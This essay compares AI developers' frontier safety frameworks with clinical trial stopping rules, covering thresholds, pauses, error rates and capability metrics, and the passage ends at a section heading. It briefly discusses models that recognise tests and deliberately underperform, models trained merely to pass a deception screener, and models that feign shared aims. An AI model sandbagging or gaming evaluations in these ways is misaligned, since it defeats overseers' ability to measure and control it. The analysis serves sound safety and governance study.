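Google DeepMind announced its policy in May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Its triggers are Critical Capability Levels, each describing the minimum a model must be able to do to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. They included the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat and the ability to fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

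Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further fine-tuning. Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, a developer would test twice at that interval, three times at Anthropic's fourfold interval, and six times at OpenAI's original twofold interval. Google DeepMind intended to leave a safety buffer to cover the gap between tests, but did not give its size.

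If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. It had some reason to allow further testing, because crude tests do produce false alarms. Either course was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without suitable security. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed for new tests after a false alarm, but Anthropic had to pause before investigating, while Google DeepMind could investigate without pausing. Google DeepMind also had not decided which safeguards each level required, and would draw up a response plan when a model triggered the tests.

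The company has replaced this text twice. Google DeepMind (2025) released version 2.0 in February 2025, which included an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Version 3.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), followed in September and listed conditions under which the company would accept the risk of continuing. A model that has reached no critical level meets them automatically. For a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, but this requirement applies to external release, "not further development". For a model that can accelerate AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale internal use.

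Google made development depend on security, as Anthropic did. It again allowed itself alternatives, since it could apply the recommended level of security or any other level it judged adequate, for example because other developers protected similar models to the same level. It set no such conditions for its misalignment levels, which it described as exploratory.

### The Seoul commitments, Meta and xAI

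A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and others joined later. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. This promise is broader than much of what the companies had in their own commitments, because it covers development and makes no exception for additional protocols. But each company sets its own thresholds, and could set them so high that the promise would hardly restrict it.

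*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve signatories that later published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Meta's framework starts with a catastrophe, such as a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows the best security practices, and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause it. Meta says it would stop developing a model only if the model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe and the company could not mitigate the risk. It would withhold a model from release if the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the catastrophe.

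The draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite a commitment to share them.

The table compares the policies whose terms are specific enough to set side by side.

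| Policy | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A test trips | Training, if security is not ready; all use, if misuse safeguards are not | Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy; board approves changes to it | Next level defined and its security in place, or a false alarm |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Company cannot rule out a threshold | Use, if no substitute safeguard is adequate; training of equally capable models, if security is not ready | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 safeguards; for training, security alone |
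| OpenAI, 2023 | High or critical grade, reached or forecast | Release at high; work on capabilities at critical | Chief executive or delegate; board can overrule | Safeguards that lower the grade |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability | Release at High; further development at Critical | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Sufficient safeguards; at Critical, a standard for them first |
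| Google DeepMind, 2024 | An early-warning test trips before safeguards are ready | Release or development, unless additional protocols suffice | Nobody named | Suitable safeguards |

Anthropic from 2024 and OpenAI from 2025 also kept the right to relax their safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

### How firm were the promises to halt?

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. One criterion was whether the company had a policy to halt development. No company scored above 50 percent on it, and eight scored 25 percent or below.

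The scores run from 0, for a subject the company never mentions, to 100, for an exemplary treatment. A score of 25 means the company partly addresses the subject, with little detail, and 50 means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". For each criterion, one researcher gave a first score, and two others checked all the scores for consistency across companies. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for each score and the passages they relied on.

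The scores rate documents, which the researchers took at face value. A company could score well by describing an elaborate procedure it had no intention of following, while one that would in fact stop but wrote little about it would score badly. The method also can't detect a threshold set too high to be useful. Because the scale rewards detail, a blunt promise to halt would probably get a modest score if the company did not explain who orders the halt and how it ends. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

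Even so, the low scores on halting fit the rest of the results. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best of any company's provisions on every criterion would have scored 54. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues accept that such discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. This discretion also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word.

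## How far do these commitments work like trial stopping rules?

People write trial protocols and safety frameworks for much the same reason. By the time bad news arrives, those in charge will have a large stake in continuing, so it helps to decide in advance what counts as bad news.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, makes the fullest case for borrowing from medicine. The institute, a British research organisation, compared large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It judged the models at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It wanted regulators to require approval before a model is sold, with the burden of proof on the developer, as it is on drug companies. It acknowledged that the comparison is weaker in one respect, because a medical device has a narrow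 purpose and the FDA mostly assesses safety in narrow contexts.

The AI Now Institute (2024) thought that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best and would face potentially intractable problems with the underlying models, which are what safety frameworks cover. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined the conditions that let drug regulation work and found that AI development meets few of them so far, though they did not rule out that it might later. Several of their objections concern whether a regulator could find out who is training what. Those objections matter less for a company applying its own rule, because it already knows what it is training, but their objections about measurement apply in full.

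| Element | Clinical trial | Safety framework | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | Harm that patients have suffered | Ability that could lead to harm | Fails |
| Sample | Patients from a population | Many tests of one model | Fails, except in experiments on human users |
| Boundary | A number | Usually a description in words | In part |
| Schedule of looks | Set by patients treated or data collected | Set by effective compute, months or planned releases | Holds where the framework sets an interval |
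| Error rates | Stated, or calculable from the rule | Neither | Fails |
| Response | Stop dosing or enrolment | Add safeguards, withhold release or stop training | In part |
| Restart | Conditions in the protocol, or the regulator's permission | Safeguards that the developer judges adequate | In part |

### Harm that has happened and harm that might

A phase I safety rule counts harm that has already happened to patients, whereas a capability threshold marks harm that other people might cause later. If a patient's platelets fall below 25,000, investigators can count that without a theory of how the drug works. To link a model's score on a biology quiz to deaths, a developer has to argue that the score predicts practical help in a laboratory, that this help would enable a novice to build a working weapon, and that somebody would try.

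In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the medical requirement that a surrogate predict the real outcome in the population concerned. Researchers who use blood pressure as a surrogate can later check who had a stroke, but they can't check an AI model's score on a biology quiz against a record of AI-assisted attacks, because compiling one would require such attacks to happen.

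Drug regulators also usually know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which medicine has established measurements and probability models, and note that side effects usually occur often enough for ordinary statistics to work. With AI, people may not be able to estimate the probabilities of the harms, or even list them. Banks had a similar problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

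Medical trials can also cause harms that nobody predicted, as the Rennes trial showed, but those harms can still show up in a patient. A capability test usually finds only the abilities that somebody thought to test for.

Researchers running a clinical trial learn by accepting that a few patients will be hurt, and Stelling and colleagues argue that other high-risk industries also became safer largely by learning from accidents. Waiting for real injuries would be wrong for AI because some harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to try again. Capability thresholds therefore have to rely on weaker evidence than a toxicity count.

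### One model, many tests

Investigators need many patients because patients differ, whereas a developer can test its one model as often as its budget allows. This is a great advantage for estimating how often harm occurs. After three patients without a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 71 percent. Kaur calculates that if 520 test prompts produce no harmful outputs, the rate is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence.

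That may still be far too high for catastrophic outputs. A model that produces one harmful output per thousand prompts has a 59 percent chance of producing none in 520 prompts, and testers would need about 3,000 prompts to cut that chance to 5 percent. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give as much information as about 150 independent ones. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who spends a session trying a hundred attacks, each building on the last, has run one trial.

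Kaur's figures are about how often a model produces harmful outputs, so they are most relevant to whether safeguards work. For capability thresholds, bad prompting by testers is often a bigger problem than having too few questions. Adding a thousand questions would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't correct for the bad prompting.

Human uplift studies, in which researchers randomly give only some participants access to a model, resemble trials much more closely. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that, for its Claude 4 report, Anthropic ran a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes experiments that can be run before a model exists, in which human experts play its part and advise one group of participants over Slack. These experiments can show researchers which steps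 are hardest and where advice helps most.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for these trials, drawn partly from clinical research. It sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. It also describes problems with applying the clinical model to AI. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may update a model halfway through, and participants in the control group may use another AI without telling the researchers. Researchers can fix the model version and monitor participants, but by the time a slow study ends, the developer may have moved on to a more capable model.

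### The boundary and the looks

A trial's boundary is a number, such as three very severe reactions in the first 20 patients. Some frameworks came close to this. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying, for example, was success at half of a list of tasks. Most thresholds, however, describe an ability, and somebody has to judge from test results whether a model has it.

Anthropic has since moved further from the trial model. In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, it says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. This resembles a trial monitoring committee that has a charter but no stopping boundary, so it may well make good decisions,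 but nobody can check them against a rule.

These commitments most resemble trial stopping rules in how they schedule interim checks. Trial statisticians schedule them by the share of data collected, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind originally scheduled theirs by growth in effective compute. Dose escalation is a closer parallel, though, because the model changes between tests, while a large trial keeps studying the same drug. The companies' fourfold and sixfold steps look large beside dose increases, which start at doubling the dose and shrink to raising it by a third. Four times the compute does not mean four times the danger, so the step sizes are not comparable, but the principle of taking smaller steps as the danger gets closer would transfer easily. Phase I investigators also wait for results before they give the next dose, whereas Anthropic's 2023 schedule allowed training to continue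 during testing.

Researchers have already used interim looks to shorten AI benchmark tests. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's boundary and software written for clinical trials to decide when a model had answered enough questions. On a collection of 206 models that handle images and text, they could stop after about a fifth of the questions if they accepted a margin of 2.5 points either way. One of their rules stops the test once there is enough confidence that a model's score is above or below a set level, which is the kind of result a capability threshold needs. But their method controls only the false alarms from checking the score repeatedly during one test of one finished model, not those from testing a succession of changing models.

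### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who knows a trial's stopping rule can calculate how often it fails, as with the 3+3 design. The frameworks state no error rates, and wording such as "significantly help" is too imprecise to calculate them from. They are also vague about how much risk the developer would accept. All twelve companies assessed by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25 percent on this, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

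An illustration shows why the missing numbers matter. The figures here are invented and do not describe any real test.

Suppose a test misses a real capability 30 percent of the time. Two independent tests both miss it 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that in 20 percent of cases, the testers don't know the technique that would bring out the capability, so every test misses it. In the other 80 percent, each test independently misses it 12.5 percent of the time. Each test still has an overall miss rate of 30 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but both now miss 21 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²). Adding more tests can't bring that figure below 20 percent.

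A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them would create the same kind of shared weakness. Kaur suggests measuring the miss rate by running the tests on a reference model that is known to have the ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. The method would still underestimate the miss rate if the new model hides its abilities and the reference model does not.

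The opposite error is to stop a safe model. If a rule-out standard makes this error 20 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false halt over five independent looks is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice the chance would probably be lower, because the errors would tend to repeat. If a model does well on a test only because it memorised similar questions in training, its successor will probably do well for the same reason.

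A trial statistician would require stronger evidence to halt at each look. To keep the total chance of a false halt at 20 percent, each of the five looks could have only a 4.4 percent chance of wrongly halting a safe model. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, this stricter test would also miss more dangerous models, raising the miss rate at each look from 30 percent to about 63 percent.

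The O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early. That can be sensible when the trial is looking for early signs that a drug works, because failing to stop early only means collecting more data. But a developer that misses a dangerous ability keeps training a dangerous model, so the simple toxicity counts used to protect patients are a better template for AI safety than this boundary.

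In Kaur's decision rule, the number of false halts a developer should accept depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. A dangerous model passes the invented test 30 percent of the time and a safe one 80 percent, so each pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.375 (0.3 / 0.8). Starting from even odds, it takes five independent passes in a row to bring the odds below 1 to 100. A safe model passes all five only about a third of the time, so a developer that allowed five tests would hold back about two in three safe models. Under this rule, it would be right to do so. A company might well reject that conclusion, but it would then have to say which of the numbers it disputes.

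*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes a protocol for making explicit, before testing begins, the trade-off between blocking safe systems and allowing risky ones. The protocol has no experimental results so far.

### Writing the test down first

Trial researchers commonly preregister their plans, which means publicly recording, before seeing any results, what they will measure and how they will judge it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls this practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Its own experiments use preregistration and clinical trial methods, such as hiding from the scorers which set-up produced an answer.

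Several recent proposals would make preregistration routine. Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the rates they aim to detect and the criteria for their decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a public, timestamped plan even earlier, before anyone builds the test. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts on their reporting standard, ask developers to state which results would establish a dangerous capability or rule it out, and whether they decided this in advance. Since exact details could help an attacker, the standard would let developers show the sensitive parts only to an independent body, which would then publish a statement.

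Fixing a pass mark in advance is probably the easiest practice to take from medicine, because a company can do it without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. One difficulty is that AI tests become outdated quickly. A year after a company sets a pass mark, every new model may pass the test, harmless or not, and the company will then have a good reason to replace it. The FDA's approach to trial amendments suggests a solution, which is to change the test before seeing the results that the change affects. A developer could freely replace an outdated test as long as it did so before running either test on the new model.

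Preregistration also does little if outsiders never see what happened next. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market.

### Stopping and starting again

When investigators stop giving a drug, they usually stop adding to the danger. The Rennes drug was an exception because its effect outlasted the dose. With AI, danger often remains after developers stop. Failed drugs sit on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell put it, with little risk that anyone will seize and repurpose them, but thieves can still take the weights of an unreleased model.

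A new dose harms nobody until an investigator gives it to someone, so the investigator can always apply the stopping rule first. But a model may gain a dangerous ability during training, between two tests, leaving the company with a model it doesn't know it must guard. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve large training runs, not just releases.

Internal use raises the same difficulty. Anthropic now publishes a general assessment of its models' risks every three to six months rather than with each new model. If it starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, and a later review of whether the decision looks reasonable. These are useful for learning from mistakes, but they can come after internal use has begun, whereas a phase I committee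 has to give its conclusions before the next dose.

A European trial protocol can set out the conditions for restarting in advance, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did. In most frameworks, though, the developer resumes when it judges its own safeguards adequate. Trial protocols also provide for permanent stops, whereas developers plan almost entirely for temporary ones. The closest they come to a permanent stop is deleting a model's weights. Anthropic's early policies allowed for this, but the company could still have trained a similar model once its safeguards were ready.

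## Can the triggering condition be stated precisely enough to apply?

Early critics of these policies wanted numerical triggers. SaferAI, which later scored the twelve frameworks, argued in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) that companies had not quantified the risk or stated how likely a harm of a given size could become before they had to act. It suggested that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling" if a developer could not rule out a 1 percent chance of extinction, which it thought was the case for ASL-3. It wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

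*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested a maximum risk to society of between 0.01 percent and 0.00000001 percent a year, before counting any safeguards. It judged that Anthropic's thresholds probably exceeded that range. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of a million, so even these critics left developers wide latitude in setting a limit.

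A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* wanted a different kind of promise. For example, a company might promise to stop scaling if a model scored above 20 on the "Hubinger Deception Screener" and resume once it scored below 10 on a more conservative test. The commenter had made up both tests. Nobody had a real test of deception reliable enough to set such a threshold, which was a large part of why the condition was hard to state precisely.

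Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, defended the early vagueness as practical. He argued that easy tests were enough while models still failed them, and that companies that waited for thorough research might wait for years while their models improved. But he also recognised that this defence weakens once models pass the easy tests, because a vague threshold leaves a lot of discretion in designing harder ones.

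Hubinger rejected the criticism more flatly, writing after the release of Claude Opus 4 that the thresholds for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, were "clearly specified". He added that Anthropic had tested the model against two of them and found it below both. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the thresholds did not exist, but a threshold can be clear enough to rule out one model and still too vague to determine whether a later model that comes closer has crossed it.

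### What would settle it?

Google DeepMind's 2024 biological threshold, which Karnofsky quotes, was a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", so that the person could do more severe harm than by other means. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes human uplift studies in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack. Such a study would provide the best available evidence of whether a model had reached this threshold.

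Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed without the model and 10 percent with it. The model has doubled the success rate, yet nine in ten novices still fail. Researchers couldn't tell from the trial whether the model "significantly" enabled them, because Google DeepMind never said how large an increase would count. They would also need about 435 novices in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Naming a success rate in advance, as Karnofsky did with his 10 percent, would help a good deal, though people would then argue about how closely the harmless tasks resemble the real ones.

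Cyber thresholds are easier to test because testers can attempt the dangerous task itself. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. Karnofsky suggests having skilled operators use a model to attack consenting organisations, as in ordinary penetration testing, and then disclose how they got in. A working exploit is hard to dispute, although "many" and "well-protected" are still open to interpretation. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since better operators might have succeeded with the same model. The ability also may not be dangerous on balance if software makers use it to find and patch the flaws first.

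Other cyber wording is too vague to serve as a trigger. A template that METR wrote for company policies describes the ability to help "disable critical infrastructure at scale, discover high-value vulnerabilities, and so on". The phrase "and so on" doesn't name an ability that an experiment could test for, though a company using the template could fill in the details.

Anthropic's 2024 threshold for AI research was numerical, set at two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, with access that outsiders rarely get. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). Capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing AI research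 probably caused most of the acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold was also a doubling, so the interval runs from well below the threshold to well above it. The estimate can't be compared directly with the threshold, because METR used a different baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic had defined its threshold in effective compute. The threshold also concerned acceleration produced by a model. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by only a little more than 1.5 times.

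More data might narrow the interval, but the evidence was also hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. METR's testers were also having trouble with public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's threshold is the most exact of the three, but it is arguably also the hardest to apply.

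### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Karnofsky's sketch is the most serious attempt to state testable triggers. He included only dangers with a non-trivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion, and only abilities that might appear fairly soon. He also left out any danger that a company could remove quickly and cheaply, since the company might as well do so immediately.

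His main innovation was to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test testers could in principle run within a year or so. The easier-to-run tests then have a clearer purpose, which is to check for skills a model would need to pass the limit eval.

| Tripwire | Hardest practical test | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Guides a non-expert to a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt equally difficult but safe laboratory work, with and without the model | How well the safe work stands in for the real thing |
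| Lifts several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with second-tier expertise attempt tasks that normally need top experts | Who is typical of such a programme |
| Lifts a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Operators attack consenting partners, aiming to match the best past attacks | Which past attacks to compare with |
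| Dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Researchers with early access try to beat their usual rate | How much faster is dramatic, and whether defenders keep up |
| Makes professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Persuasion experts use the model to beat the best known cost per changed vote | Whether views reported in an experiment last until an election |
| Does the work of a top company's AI research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeds up progress | The model attempts real research tasks; developers track overall progress | Whether the tasks are typical, and what caused any speed-up |

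The second test has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Persuasion is probably the easiest of the six to quantify, because researchers already publish estimates of what it costs to change a vote.

Karnofsky offered most of his numbers as illustrations that a developer could change to suit its own tolerance for risk, and none of the threat analyses behind his list had yet become an in-depth public report. He also conceded that a model might pass a limit eval and still be unable to cause harm outside the test. His answer was close to a rule-out standard. Because testers would have no practical way left to find out whether the model could cause harm, even the best trigger would require the developer to assume a strong possibility of danger without confirming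 it.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026, quick tests could no longer establish whether Anthropic's models posed a low or high risk in biology, much as Karnofsky had expected. The models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results weren't strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic reported that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

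Anthropic also supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, an experiment in a real laboratory. In its announcement, it did not describe the design or give figures. It said the results remained ambiguous, in particular because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A late trial result can still show that a newer model is dangerous, but it is poor evidence that the model is safe. If the older model clearly helped novices, a more capable successor with the same access almost certainly would too, but we learn little about the successor if the older model made little difference.

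Anthropic had some incentive to find its thresholds ambiguous, since it was dropping its pause pledge in the same announcement. The finding is still credible because others had anticipated the problem. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had warned that some tests were close to saturation, where models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. It cited five categories from LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, and an earlier Claude model already matched or beat humans in two of them. Open Philanthropy wanted tests hard enough that a good score would demonstrate a risk.

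The ambiguity was a bigger problem outside Anthropic than inside it. The company could add safeguards even when it wasn't sure a model had crossed a threshold. But it had also hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, and its argument turned out to be weak when it couldn't say whether the threshold had been crossed.

### Margins and rule-out standards

Developers have two standard ways of coping with a line they cannot see clearly, the safety margin and the rule-out standard.

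Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, proposes building in a safety margin by looking for "precursory capabilities", the skills a model needs before it can perform the dangerous act. Developers would arrange these in zones, from basic abilities up to the red line, to get several warnings rather than one. This depends on knowing which skills are indispensable. A model could reach the dangerous ability by an unexpected route without triggering one of the warnings.

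A margin also makes developers stop earlier. Anthropic's original buffer was a sixfold increase in effective compute, which takes about six months (log 6 / log 35 = 0.50 years) at the rate of progress it estimated for 2018 to 2024, about 35-fold a year. A developer without safeguards would have to stop about six months before its models became dangerous, or earlier still if its estimate of where danger begins was too cautious. If progress became twice as fast, the same buffer would give only three months of warning. Developers would have to widen it to keep six months, just when competition made stopping early most harmful to them.

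The rule-out standard, which Anthropic adopted in 2024, doesn't require an estimate of how close a model is to the threshold. But once every new model does well enough on the quick tests to suggest it might be dangerous, the developer can't rule out the danger for any of them, and the trigger stays on permanently for harmless and dangerous models alike. That is tolerable if the response is a filter on biology questions, and developers have mostly used the standard for responses of roughly that kind. A pause in training would be much harder to sustain, because the developer might have no test that could ever justify resuming.

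Some critics would accept that drawback. They suggest that a careful person in 2020 would have promised to pause if AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. They argue that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should act as if they had made that promise and pause until safety researchers at least agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. The critics think a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, so they are not much troubled by disputes over whether a model technically reached a milestone.

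People do get used to each new ability and raise the threshold. But nobody made this promise in 2020, and anyone who writes it afterwards already knows which triggers would be met, much like a trial sponsor who picks a subgroup after seeing the results. Someone in 2020 might just as easily have named fluent conversation as a trigger. The thought experiment supports writing triggers down early more than it shows that any particular one has been crossed.

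### When the test is too precise

A different commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* worried more about the demand for concrete tests than about vague thresholds. The commenter expected that people under pressure for results would measure whatever was easy to measure, overestimate their understanding, and stop looking for what they had missed. The commenter thought that insisting on concrete commitments without reliable measures of safety might do active harm.

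A company whose model scored 25 on the imaginary deception screener could train it until it scored 9, but might only have taught it to recognise the questions. The company would still have met the exact terms of its commitment. This could happen without any cheating, since an engineer who sincerely believes the first score was a fluke will find reasons to prefer the second test.

One defence against evasion is to make the definition too broad on purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss a proposed limit on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel that work as something else. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Nobody could evade it, but it would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield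 therefore allow exceptions, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI development. They also want a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it.

### A common measure of capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a trigger based on a general measure of capability rather than on a particular danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal figures for how well its models predict text. He wanted developers to use this measure to compare models and to set shared safety standards.

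Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for things like solving problems and writing working code. Pretraining loss measures the first stage only. Software splits the text into N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives some probability p to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log p:

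loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the last model, where a perplexity of 2.1 is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

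This loss figure is attractive as a trigger because it doesn't saturate as quiz scores do, and developers have it before the second stage of training begins. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and adds Anthropic's own curve. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it ignores reinforcement learning.

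Kaplan compared loss with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale of difficulty. Not every model has to take every test. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

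| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into the later stage of training.

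Developers could also manipulate the number. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign probability zero to any token containing a Z, which would make its loss on that token infinite (−log 0). Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether a change in training methods counts as manipulation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour a limit on perplexity as a first standard that a third party could enforce and others could improve.

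Nobody can tell what a model can do from its loss figure, even an honest one. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarks that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Loss figures from different companies also aren't directly comparable, because the companies use different data and split text into tokens differently. A shared test set could fix much of this.

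Kaplan would track a capability score measured once all training is complete, along with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The score would have flagged o3. But Kaplan's comparison shows only that loss is a poor guide to the score, which does not itself measure danger. A model could gain ten points by improving at mathematics without becoming more useful to a bioterrorist. General measures like these are better suited to deciding when a developer must run the slow, expensive tests than to replacing those tests.

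## What have developers done when a threshold came near?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide what to do with a model that might be too dangerous for its safeguards. Between May 2025 and November 2026, their responses ranged from adding filters to postponing a training run. Outsiders can't always tell which of these steps a written policy required, partly because the companies tended to announce several steps together.

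### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

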